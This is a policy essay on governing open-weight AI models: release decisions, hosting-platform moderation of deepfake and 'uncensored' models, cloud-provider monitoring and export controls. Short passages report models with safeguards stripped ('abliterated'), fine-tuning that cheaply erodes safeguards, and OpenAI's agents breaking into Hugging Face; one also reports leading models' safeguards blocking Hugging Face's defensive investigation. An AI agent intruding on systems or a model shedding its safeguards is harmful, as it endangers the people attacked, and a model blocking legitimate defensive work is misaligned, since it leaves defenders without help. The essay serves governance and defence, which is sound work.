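For the great majority of models, the developer alone should decide how openly to release them. It knows the model best and can act quickly, and most models are too weak or specialised to justify a review. Requiring permission would also give officials power over which models people may study and adapt. Officials could abuse that power, especially since people disagree about which content a model should refuse to produce.

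The case is weaker for powerful models because a developer may benefit from publishing one while others suffer the harm. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's own computers. Such a company has a strong commercial reason to publish, whatever its safety tests show. A written safety policy doesn't guarantee much either. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without publicly assessing them against its own framework.

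When outsiders review a release decision, it can still draw on the developer's knowledge but is harder to distort. Thinking Machines proposes that a developer choose, at each step, the most open option the evidence supports. The developer might begin by giving security teams API access, then let approved users fine-tune the model on the company's servers and give some safety researchers access to the model's internal workings. The public could then use a monitored version before the company decides whether to publish the weights. Developers learn from each step and defenders get time to prepare, so a model that is too dangerous to publish now may become safe enough later.

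Thinking Machines also has a commercial interest in this plan, since it sells Tinker, a fine-tuning service that fits one of the intermediate steps. More importantly, it has not yet said what evidence would justify moving to the next step or what would stop a release. The company decided for itself that Inkling had passed, and its post summarises the results without giving the scores. METR's advice that developers disclose their thresholds in advance applies here too.

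An industry body could set the thresholds for everyone. Developers understand one another's methods, can update a standard faster than a legislature can change a law, and can agree on rules that cross borders. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has called for model providers and open-source communities to develop shared rules on risk disclosure and prohibited uses. A common standard would also keep cautious companies from losing customers to rivals with lower standards. But the members might agree on lax rules because they all want to release models. If closed developers dominated the body, they could set rules that hurt their open competitors. The body would also have no power over a company that refused to join.

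A government can impose rules on companies that would never adopt them voluntarily. It can also use secret intelligence about attackers, and it answers to the public for the result. These advantages matter most when a single release could harm people who have never used the model. In August 2026, according to Axios, the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. That month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models near the state of the art in hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". A regulator could test for that specific danger. Krywko also quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who was worried about an entire economy built on open models and warned in July that "full AI communism" could follow if they came to dominate. OpenAI earns most when customers use its closed models, so it has a financial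 interest in both arguments.

A general ban on open weights would take useful tools away from defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face couldn't use leading American models to help investigate because their safeguards blocked it, so it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. Z.ai argues that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software need advanced defensive tools as much as the organisations that Anthropic selects do.

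A ban in one country could also miss the most capable models. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models in Raschka's comparison, and Amazon's Ergo led the American ones. A US ban on publishing weights would have blocked Ergo's release but left the more capable Kimi available. The US could restrict American companies' use of Kimi, but this would do little to stop a criminal who already had a copy.

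These arguments support different decision-makers for different models. Developers should decide alone about models well below published danger thresholds, but should need an outside review when a model approaches a threshold. If the reviewers think it crosses the threshold, a public authority should be able to delay or prohibit publication, with a deadline, written reasons and a right of appeal. Unlike the reviewers, the authority could weigh the dangers of release against its benefits. A small developer would face no new burden unless its model was unusually dangerous.

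### When another developer publishes an equivalent model

Any of these arrangements can fail if only some developers follow it. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, but Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that progress in open models had made such restrictions largely irrelevant. The scores of GLM-5.3, an open model, partly support this view. By August it matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but remained well behind at turning them into attacks. Anthropic's restrictions still kept some abilities from becoming widely available, though perhaps not for long.

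The problem gets worse as more companies become able to build dangerous models. Suppose five developers have equivalent models that are too dangerous to publish, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 41%. The most optimistic developer in effect decides for everyone, even if the other four are careful.

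Restraint in releasing models can still give defenders time to prepare. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a period in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can do so. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a small group of trusted organisations access to an early Mythos model before wider release for this purpose. The extra time is useful only if fixes reach the public. Epoch AI's Firefox result shows that an attacker can learn from a published fix while users wait for the update, so software makers also need to deliver updates faster.

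Developers sometimes justify a release by saying that someone else will soon publish a similar model. This argument is much weaker than pointing to a model that is already public, because the other release may never happen. Two companies could each publish for fear that the other is about to, even if neither was willing to go first. A rule on marginal risk should therefore compare a release only with models that people can already download.

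To solve the problem properly, more than one country would have to adopt similar thresholds, but Özcan and colleagues found no international agreement on open-weight models in 2025. Until there is one, a developer that withholds a model could tell public testing institutes in confidence which ability worried it and how it discovered that ability. The institutes could then test the next open model for the same ability, ideally before its developer publishes the weights.

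## Setting duties for platforms that host model files

Most people who download an open-weight model get it from a hosting platform. The platform usually knows less about the model than the developer does, but it decides whether the file stays up, how easily people can find it and who may download it. It can also make these decisions about modified versions that the original developer has never heard of.

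### What a platform can see and do

A platform's staff can see the uploader's account, the files, and the model's page, which may include the uploader's description, search tags and sample images. They can't tell what a model does by looking at its weights, so they have to run the model or trust the description.

Automatic scans mostly look for security problems in model files. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) reports that Hugging Face scans every upload for malware, for code that could take over a computer when someone loads the model, and for passwords left in the files. No other platform in the comparison scans as thoroughly, and the Chinese platform ModelScope lets any user upload freely. A model built to make abusive images can pass all of Hugging Face's scans because the file does no damage to the computer.

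| Action | What it achieves | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Read the description and sample images | Catches models that uploaders openly advertise for a forbidden purpose | Uploaders can disguise the wording or leave the page blank |
| Scan the files | Finds malicious code and exact copies of files the platform has already removed | A small change to the file defeats an exact match |
| Require a login or approval | Puts off casual users and records who downloaded the model | An approved user can pass the file on |
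| Label the model or hide it from search | Warns users, or makes chance discovery less likely | Anyone with the link can still download it |
| Remove the model | Ends downloads from that page | Existing copies keep working |
| Suspend the uploader | Stops a prolific uploader from adding more models | The same person can open another account |

Restricted downloads are a compromise between publishing a file and withholding it. The publisher can require users to fill in a form, as LAION does for its cleaned dataset, so that it knows whom to warn about a fault, but people can lie on the form. Manual approval is stricter but requires someone to check each applicant. The developer should normally do this, since it knows better than the platform who has a good reason to use the model.

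Once someone downloads a model, the platform can't see how they use it and can't delete their copy, although a platform that also runs models on its own computers can monitor how people use them there.

### Models as content and as tools

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) gave the first detailed account of why models are hard to moderate, based on incidents at Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, a site for sharing image generators. It argues that a model can contain content, as a video does, and also be an open-ended tool. For example, a model trained on one woman's photographs contains something of her likeness, but the user's prompt determines whether it produces a holiday picture or a pornographic one. This makes it harder to judge whether a model breaks a rule than whether a photograph does, since a moderator can look at the photograph and decide.

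Platforms were responding with licences, restrictions on access and use, automated moderation, and policies they developed in public. Gorwa and Veale consider these measures important but limited. For example, a licence does little to stop someone willing to break it, and a user who has logged in can still copy the file. Gorwa and Veale still think regulators could usefully intervene through platforms, provided the platforms act carefully and fairly.

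Fairness is difficult when staff decide case by case. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi but Not of Biden*, a Hugging Face co-founder removed one of several models that imitated the Chinese president's singing voice. The co-founder said making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of the underlying software, and that Hugging Face prohibited impersonation without consent. Models that did essentially the same with Joe Biden's voice stayed up. Either decision might be defensible, but a platform needs a reason for treating the two presidents differently.

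### Models that imitate real people

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (*Deepfakes on Demand*, 2025) measured how widely people were sharing models made to imitate real individuals. They first collected every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, with nearly 15 million downloads since November 2022. About 80% were LoRAs, small add-on files that change what a larger image model produces. Online guides suggest that someone with a powerful home computer can train one from about 20 photographs in as little as 15 minutes.

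Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 imitated women. Most of the people imitated worked in film, television or music, 14 were performers in pornography, and 13 were internet personalities. Some people imitated in the wider sample were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The researchers then examined 15,349 versions of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They left out models with few downloads and labelled the rest by hand, using names and descriptions. They found 2,081 that imitated real people, 96% of them women. Civitai hosted 1,884 of these and Hugging Face 197.

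These figures don't show how many of the models were meant for pornography. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and 0.2% had the tag "nude". But uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags, because Civitai prohibited suggestive depictions of real people. The researchers chose not to generate any images, so they couldn't check what the models would produce. They also couldn't count models that people kept private.

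Civitai's rules applied mainly to the pictures on the site, so an uploader could offer a model of a real woman as long as the sample images contained nothing indecent. Hugging Face already prohibited content published without the consent of the people it depicted. Its 197 models were still available, even though they probably broke that rule. Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of consent on any of the pages they examined.

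Suspending the most active uploaders could have had a large effect. Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded a "Celebrity" model to Civitai, 1,397 had uploaded only one. The other 1,407 had uploaded about 96% of the models, including 975 from a single user.

### How payment companies changed Civitai's rules

In 2023 Civitai encouraged users to make models of real people. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* described a feature that let users offer virtual currency for the best model of a person they named. At least one request was for a private person with no significant public presence online.

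In April 2025, Civitai banned content depicting incest, self-harm and certain fetishes after pressure from payment processors, as 404 Media reported in *Civitai Is Banning AI Generated Incest and Diapers*. It still allowed models of real people, but made them harder to find and stopped their makers from earning money on the site. A month later it lost its card processor anyway. From May 23, users would be unable to buy the site's currency or start new memberships by card, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

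On May 22, Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images of real people, including innocuous ones. Its *Policy Update* (2025) said this was required to continue talks with specialist payment companies. Civitai also cited new laws in the US and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that a rival site, Tensor.Art, restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same financial pressure.

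Payment companies got Civitai to act after years of criticism had failed, because a business like Civitai can hardly operate without card payments. But they are poor judges of what a platform should host, since they don't have to publish a standard or hear appeals. They also have little influence over a site that charges nothing. The ban that Civitai adopted to satisfy them covered harmless portraits as well as pornography. A law could target the same abuse while still allowing models of people who consent.

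### The rules in 2026

Hugging Face still bases its policy on consent. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026), which records the version in force in May, quotes the company as treating consent "as a core value" when judging content its rules don't specifically cover. Clear violations are "subject to immediate action".

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, compared the published rules of seven platforms for image models. The table shows four of them, including the Chinese platforms ModelScope and LiblibAI.

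| Does the platform prohibit or restrict it? | Hugging Face | Civitai | ModelScope | LiblibAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minors in sexual contexts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Realistic sexual content | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Likenesses of real people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cruel violence and abuse | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Political misinformation | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright and similar infringement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

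Strict rules don't guarantee that a platform is free of restricted content. LiblibAI restricts 16 of the study's 17 categories, yet the researchers found 1,708 models there that openly advertised something in those categories. They found 20 on ModelScope and 621 on Hugging Face. The platforms differ in size and audience, so these counts can't be used to rank how well they enforce their rules.

Hugging Face has come under pressure over its enforcement. In July 2026 the watchdog AI Forensics reported that seven of nine highly ranked image-editing tools running on the site readily edited a picture of a clothed woman to undress her. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter to the company about the findings. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to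 the European Commission, the French media regulator and a police reporting service.

Models that can help with cyberattacks are harder to judge than models made to undress people. In July, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 language models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning someone had removed their safeguards. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the company removed one marketed for cyberattacks but left many others up. Removing them all would hurt defenders, who sometimes need a model that won't refuse their requests. Hugging Face needed one itself after a break-in. It would be more reasonable for platforms to remove models that uploaders market for crime, and to restrict downloads of others only when tests show that they are unusually capable.

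Stokel-Walker also notes that Nvidia has bought Hugging Face. Nvidia makes both chips and models, so it has a financial interest in which models stay available. An outside body should therefore hear appeals about Nvidia's models and those of its direct competitors.

### Review before upload or action after a complaint

Reviewing models before upload can stop a model before anyone downloads it, and works best when the rule is narrow. According to Hawkins and colleagues, Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making child sexual abuse material. The researchers found no models on Civitai that were designed to make photorealistic pictures of minors. Such checks still miss many models. Wang and colleagues later identified 1,105 models across eight platforms that advertised sexual content involving minors, a category that also includes drawn pictures.

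Reviewing every model by hand would be impractical. If each review took half an hour, checking the three million models on Hugging Face would take nearly 800 people a year. Developers also upload new versions frequently, often to fix faults in earlier ones. If every version has to wait for approval, people will keep using the faulty one in the meantime, and volunteer developers may move to a platform that doesn't review models.

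Automatic filters are faster but easy to manipulate. A filter that relies on words alone can miss a harmful model and block a harmless one. Wang and colleagues found 66 models whose names disguised sensitive words, as in "Su1cide". Four developers added dozens of politically sensitive Chinese phrases to their models' descriptions, hoping to trace unauthorised copies. The phrases could also cause a strict platform's filters to remove those copies.

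Reviewing models before they are posted could also turn a platform into a publisher. EU law generally protects a host from liability for users' illegal files if it doesn't know about them and acts quickly once it does. Voluntary checks don't automatically end that protection. But a platform that examines and approves each model knows more about what it hosts, and may reject anything controversial to be safe. It would also gain considerable power over which research and political expression people can share.

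A platform that acts only after a complaint avoids most of these burdens, but people can download a harmful model before anyone reports it. If the model imitates a real person, that person may never learn that it exists. Even public exposure doesn't guarantee quick action. In *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Transformer found models of real people still on Hugging Face more than a week after 404 Media had reported on them. A competitor or an embarrassed politician can also use a false complaint to get a lawful model taken down.

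Combining the two works better than either alone. The platform can automatically scan every upload for malware and files it has already removed. It can hold a model for human review if the uploader's description suggests sexual content involving minors, or if the model imitates a real person. Hawkins and colleagues suggest requiring evidence of consent before a platform hosts a model of a real person. The platform can publish everything else immediately and respond to complaints. An established developer could then release a new version of a translation model without waiting for human review.

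### What removal achieves when copies move elsewhere

Civitai's rule changes provide the best evidence on what happens after a platform removes models. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes how users organised to save more than 5,000 of the banned models of real people and upload them to Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* explains that users could find them through an archive of Civitai's models, which showed each model's name and sample images and linked to a working copy on Hugging Face. Hugging Face, like Civitai, had rules against sexual content made without consent.

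Wang and colleagues studied one such archive, CivArchive, which has no published content policy or procedure for removing models. On April 24, 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules, CivArchive added a large batch of harmful models from Civitai. Of the 8,318 harmful models the researchers found on CivArchive, Civitai had already removed 997, or 12%. The share of Civitai's removed models that survive on CivArchive could be much higher or lower than 12%, because the researchers didn't start with a list of everything Civitai had removed.

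The new copies were concentrated in relatively few accounts. CivArchive linked to 3,820 files on Hugging Face, which belonged to 424 accounts. About 80% of the collections that held these files had no description or an empty one, so users and moderators could not easily tell what was inside. Hugging Face could have disrupted much of the archive by investigating those accounts and requiring descriptions for large collections of image models.

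Removal can still deter casual misusers, as the second International AI Safety Report argues. A searchable archive weakens that deterrent, but only for people who know it exists. None of these studies measured how many people gave up after a model disappeared from Civitai. Removal also ends a platform's contribution to the harm, including any money it makes from the model, even if it doesn't stop a determined user.

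Wang and colleagues recommend that platforms share hashes of the models they remove and tell one another about removals. This would catch exact copies with little effort, but converting a file to another format or changing it slightly would give it a new hash. Platforms could also look for shared contact details and payment links. In one case the researchers connected 668 models on three platforms, nearly all through a shared price list and a document showing 914 completed orders. Suspending one account would hardly affect such a business. Each platform should still decide for itself whether to remove a model, because a model that breaks one site's rules may be lawful and acceptable on another.

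### A procedure for complaints

Suppose a teacher finds a model page that shows her name and photographs. A platform could handle complaints like hers as follows.

1. The platform asks for the model's address, the version, and the law or rule it appears to break. Gorwa and Veale propose that complainants submit "evidence packs". The teacher's pack could contain proof of her identity and a copy of the page. She should not have to run the model and create a nude picture of herself. Someone complaining about a language model that gives dangerous instructions would need to supply the requests and answers, so that staff can check them. Suspected child abuse material should go straight to a body with legal authority to examine it.

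2. If the complaint is plausible and the harm serious, the platform hides the model and stops downloads within a day while it investigates. It then decides within a fixed period, such as a week, whether to restore, label, restrict or remove it. Staff should consider what the uploader made the model for as well as what it can do. A model of one private woman with sexual sample images has an obvious purpose, whereas almost any general image model can be misused.

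3. The platform tells the uploader which rule applies, what evidence it relied on and how to respond, without identifying the complainant unless the uploader needs to know. In serious cases it should stop downloads before sending this notice, so that nobody has time to save copies. Civitai announced its ban on real people before it removed their models, which may have made them easier to save.

4. Staff search for identical files and for models that list the removed one as their source. They remove exact copies but check modified versions separately, because someone may have fixed the fault or kept only a harmless part. They also send the file's hash and the reason for removal to other platforms, including any that hold copies listed by an archive.

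5. Either side can appeal to someone who took no part in the original decision. The uploader can send a counter-notice showing, for example, that the person agreed to the model or that the complainant is lying. The teacher can appeal if the platform leaves the model up. Files should stay unavailable during an appeal if restoring them could cause serious harm, but a lawful research model shouldn't remain hidden for months because the platform is slow.

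6. At least once a year, the platform publishes the number of complaints in each category, its decisions, how long they took, how many it reversed on appeal and how many copies reappeared. It reports government requests separately, so that outsiders can look for political bias. It leaves a short notice at the removed model's address explaining which rule applied, without naming the victim or linking to a copy.

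A small platform may not have enough staff to meet these deadlines for every complaint. It could deal with sexual images and other urgent cases first, and share an appeals panel with other small platforms. If it can't respond even to urgent complaints, it should stop accepting models that imitate real people.

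## Setting duties for cloud and compute providers

Someone who has downloaded a model file still needs a computer that can run it. A laptop can run a small model, but the largest ones need expensive servers, which many people rent from a cloud company. A cloud company can therefore prevent some misuse that hosting platforms cannot. How much misuse it can notice and prevent depends on the service it sells.

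### Three services

A company that rents out chips gives remote control of its machines to customers and does not normally look at what customers run on them. A managed fine-tuning service runs the training itself, using a model the customer chooses and examples the customer supplies. A hosted inference service runs a finished model on its own computers and sends customers the answers to their requests.

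| Service | What the provider can know | What it can control | Duties that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting out chips | Who pays, which machines they use and for how long | Access to the machines | Protect unreleased weights, identify large customers, notice very large training runs |
| Managed fine-tuning | The customer, the original model, the training examples and the result | Which jobs run, and whether the customer can take the new weights away | Screen the examples, test the result, refuse abusive jobs |
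| Hosted inference | The customer, the model, the requests and the answers | Which models it offers, filters and user accounts | Enforce rules on use, watch for misuse, replace faulty models |

All three providers can cut off a customer, but usually only the last two can tell from their own records whether that is justified. Large cloud companies often sell all three services, so each service needs its own duties.

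A staged release of an open model fails if someone steals the unreleased weights partway through. Cloud companies secure the buildings, hardware and network, while the developer decides which of its staff can access the weights. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) judge that good practice on both sides stops most opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not hackers backed by a government. A developer withholding a dangerous model therefore needs stronger protection than cloud companies provide by default.

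### Monitoring hosted models and fine-tuning

A company that runs an open-weight model for customers has much of the control that the developer gave up. It can filter requests, suspend accounts, watermark the model's output and replace a faulty version for all its customers at once. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), an opinion piece against export controls, argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to act. This is convincing for hosted inference, because the same firm has both the knowledge and the control needed to act.

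Monitoring software can check for a few serious kinds of misuse and send only suspicious cases to a person, so staff do not have to read every conversation. It should look at patterns as well as single requests. A question about a software flaw may come from a security team, but an account that tests the same flaw on hundreds of unrelated companies' systems probably does not belong to one.

Any company with enough hardware can host an open model, so a host that monitors use may lose customers to one that does not. A legal duty to monitor would therefore need to cover every host serving a given market. Small hosts could meet it with filters from the model's developer.

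Fine-tuning services should refuse training examples that are plainly meant to produce abuse images or working cyberattacks. Ordinary, harmless datasets can also weaken a model's safeguards, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes. The provider should therefore compare how the model responds to dangerous requests before and after training, and tell the customer what changed. If the customer wants a copy of the new weights, the provider should do both before handing them over, since it will have no control over them afterwards.

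A customer who wants to avoid these checks can rent chips and fine-tune a model on them. In the experiments on filtered training data described earlier, the computing needed to restore missing knowledge cost about $100 or less. A company that rents out chips is unlikely to spot such a small job in its billing records.

### Compute providers as intermediaries for regulators

Heim and colleagues propose that companies renting out large amounts of computing power help governments oversee the most advanced AI. Banks do something similar when they identify their customers and report suspicious payments. The proposal gives compute providers four roles:

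- **Securer:** protect models, training data and trade secrets from theft.
- **Record keeper:** record who used how much computing power, so that investigators can trace a model after an incident.
- **Verifier:** check customers' identities and whether their computer use matches what they have told the regulator.
- **Enforcer:** limit or end access for customers who break the rules.

The proposal covers companies that supply computing power, including developers with their own data centres. It leaves out services that offer ready-made models, although Heim and colleagues say the same roles could help regulate those too.

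A provider can learn a good deal without reading customers' code or data. Its bills show how many chips a customer used and for how long, which sets an upper limit on the amount of computation:

maximum operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds

Suppose a customer rents 1,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second. The customer can perform at most about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in that time. That is roughly a fortieth of the 10^26 operations at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run, so the provider can rule out a reportable run from its bills alone.

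Power use and network traffic help show what the chips were doing. Heim and colleagues expected a very large training run to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with heavy traffic between machines and little to the internet. In one set of experiments, software used such technical data to distinguish AI jobs based on ten model designs with 95% accuracy. The researchers had run most of those jobs themselves, so real customers' work would probably be harder to classify. Even a 5% error rate could be too high, because a provider that wrongly flagged 5% of 10,000 innocent jobs would have 500 false alarms to investigate.

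Customers can disguise a training run, but doing so usually wastes computing power. They can also split the run among several providers. Heim and colleagues argued that splitting a run would be hard for the next generation of models, because each generation needed about ten times as much computation as the last and few companies could supply even a tenth of that amount. More efficient training weakens this argument, and they recommend reviewing the threshold regularly.

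Without seeing code or data, a provider cannot currently tell which model a customer is running, or block one model while allowing others. For open-weight models, the proposal is therefore most useful before release, when it could alert a regulator that someone is training a powerful model while there is still time to test it. After release, most people who modify or run the model will use far too little computing power to attract attention.

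### The US plan to identify foreign cloud customers

On January 29, 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024), the proposal drew on a January 2021 executive order about foreign hackers' use of American cloud services and the 2023 executive order on AI.

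The rule would also apply to foreign companies that resell American cloud services, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use of U.S. Cloud* explains. Both American cloud companies and these resellers would have to verify their customers' identities, and the government could restrict access for customers involved in malicious hacking. Cloud companies would have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used for such hacking.

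Heim and colleagues supported identity checks for customers who use enough computing power to train a frontier model. Few customers use that much, so a provider can feasibly find out who really owns each company. A proposal to check every foreign customer is harder to justify. Critics said it would threaten privacy and drive business away from American companies while doing little to stop hackers. It also left out domestic customers, who can misuse a model just as easily.

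The rule does not appear to have taken effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, listed it as proposed in March 2025, and there is no sign of a final version since. President Trump rescinded the 2023 order in January 2025. This removed the instruction behind the AI reporting requirement but left the 2021 order on hacking in place.

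This proposal is easy to confuse with two others. The first, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, controlled exports of chips and some closed models' weights. It also aimed to limit China's use of data centres in other countries, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls*. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. *Throwing Away the Toaster*, a lawyer's article in National Law Review, concluded that after the rescission no US export control would restrict renting out cloud computing. The second was a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. The department withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

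Some identity checks have returned as conditions on chip sales. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes a US policy on licensing exports of certain AI chips to China and Macau. Recipients must screen their customers and prevent prohibited users from accessing the chips remotely. These conditions apply only to chips sold under such a licence, so they are much narrower than a general duty on cloud companies.

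### What export controls can still reach

Export controls require companies to get a licence before they send sensitive goods or technology abroad. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". The published file is a poor chokepoint because, as an article in Just Security points out, controlling downloads would end open access by forcing developers to check every recipient's identity, and would do little about domestic misuse. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the AI Diffusion Rule exempted published weights.

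A government has more control over a domestic developer's weights before they are published. For Kimi, that government is China's. In July 2026, the Trivium China Podcast discussed a Financial Times report that Chinese regulators were considering tighter export controls on AI models, including transfers of weights abroad. Such controls could prevent the public release of the next Kimi model but could not recall weights that are already public.

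Governments can also restrict chips, which are much harder to copy than files. This limits how much computing power a country can buy, but reaching a given level of ability takes less and less of it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that more efficient software is making AI cheaper and able to run on more kinds of device. Chip controls also have no effect on chips a customer already owns, or on those it rents in another country unless the rules cover remote access.

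Governments can also try to control access to hosted models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to two closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) reports that the government lifted the restriction nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. The order worked, though clumsily, because Anthropic could switch the models off. A similar order for Kimi would have to reach every company hosting it, and foreign hosts and people with their own copies could keep using it.

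Governments can still regulate companies on their own territory that host or use foreign models. According to Lawfare, by September 2026 US politicians were discussing whether to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, published by Tech Policy Press, supports risk requirements for open models but calls a ban a terrible idea.

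A duty on hosts to prevent misuse would apply equally to Chinese and American models without restricting harmless uses. *You Can't Export Control the Future*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that policymakers have paid too much attention to chips and too little to cloud services, identity checks and monitoring.

### How much hardware an open model needs

The case for cloud duties is strongest when people cannot run a model without a cloud company. The main requirement is usually memory, because the chips have to hold all the model's weights. A rough estimate is:

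memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two models it published in 2025, has about 20 billion weights and stores most of them at roughly four bits each. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion weights, also stored mostly at four bits each. The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same size, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*.

| | gpt-oss-20b | Kimi K3 |
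|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 20 billion × 4 ÷ 8 | 2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 |
| Estimated memory for the weights | 10 gigabytes | 1,400 gigabytes |
| Hardware that can hold them | One 16-gigabyte graphics card in a home computer | One server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, about 2,300 gigabytes in total |

Kimi's released files total 1,560 gigabytes, somewhat more than this estimate, because some weights use more than four bits (*I researched the practical GPU specs for Kimi-K3*, Hugging Face post). It would take 98 of the home graphics cards just to hold them. Even eight data-centre chips with 192 gigabytes each have slightly too little memory (Yotta Labs, 2026). Kimi uses only 104 billion of its weights to produce each word fragment, which saves computation but little memory, because the next fragment may need different weights.

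Cloud companies can't stop someone from running gpt-oss-20b at home. Kimi is too large for most people's own hardware, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* expects the risk of misuse from the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. But Kimi can run on a single eight-chip server, which many businesses and criminal groups can afford to rent or buy. A provider renting one out would see an order that looks like thousands of others and is thousands of times smaller than the training runs Heim and colleagues want providers to notice. Groups that buy their own server don't need a cloud company.

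People who don't own or rent a server that can run a large model such as Kimi can still pay a host for a single request. This is a good reason to give hosts the main duty to monitor misuse. The benefit of monitoring by hosts is partly temporary, because models small enough to run on home computers soon catch up with older large ones.

### Customers who move abroad

Strict rules in one country may lead customers to use providers elsewhere. Moving a large training run is difficult because few companies have enough chips, but a customer who needs only one server has many more choices.

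Heim and colleagues recommend international standards and a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. The US and its allies could also sell advanced chips only to countries that supervise their cloud companies. This would give other governments a reason to join, but it could hurt American chip makers, and it would work only while the US and its partners stay ahead in chip technology.

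Some developers avoid outside providers by building their own data centres. A developer that is its own compute provider has little reason to report itself. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections and whistleblower protection for these companies.

### Confidentiality and cutting off service

If a cloud company could inspect everything on the machines it rents out, hospitals and banks would lose much of the privacy they gain from using open models. Foreign customers may also fear that American companies will pass their data to the US government. Heim and colleagues cite a surveillance law under which the government ordered Microsoft in 2022 to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts.

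Many modern chips offer a partial solution called confidential computing, which hides a customer's code and data even from the owner of the machine. The customer could use it to prove one fact, such as having run a required safety test, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues caution that nobody has fully proven these methods in everyday commercial use. Confidential computing would also hide misuse from a provider that has not arranged for such proofs in advance.

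It makes sense to let companies that rent out chips rely on identity checks, billing records and technical data, and to require the government to get a warrant before seeing a customer's files. Hosted inference services can reasonably scan requests automatically, as long as they tell customers what they look for and delete harmless records quickly. A hospital could be exempt if it monitors its own staff's use of the model.

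Providers should also match the penalty to the evidence. Heim and colleagues list milder options than closing an account, such as stopping one job or reducing the customer's computing power. A provider should act immediately against a cyberattack in progress. In less urgent cases, it should warn customers, hear their explanations and give them time to retrieve their data, because a mistaken shutdown could take a clinic's software offline.

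## Assigning responsibility when someone modifies the model

Once someone fine-tunes or merges an open-weight model, the developer's test results may no longer apply, and the person who modified it may be the only one who knows what changed. A developer can try to use the model's licence to impose duties on anyone who modifies it, and a government can impose them by law, as the EU has begun to do.

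### How a licence is meant to bind later users

Copyright law generally forbids people from copying or altering someone else's work without permission. A model's licence grants that permission on conditions, such as not using the model for surveillance. Someone who breaks a condition loses permission, so any further copying infringes copyright. The licence can also require anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, to impose the same conditions on the next recipient.

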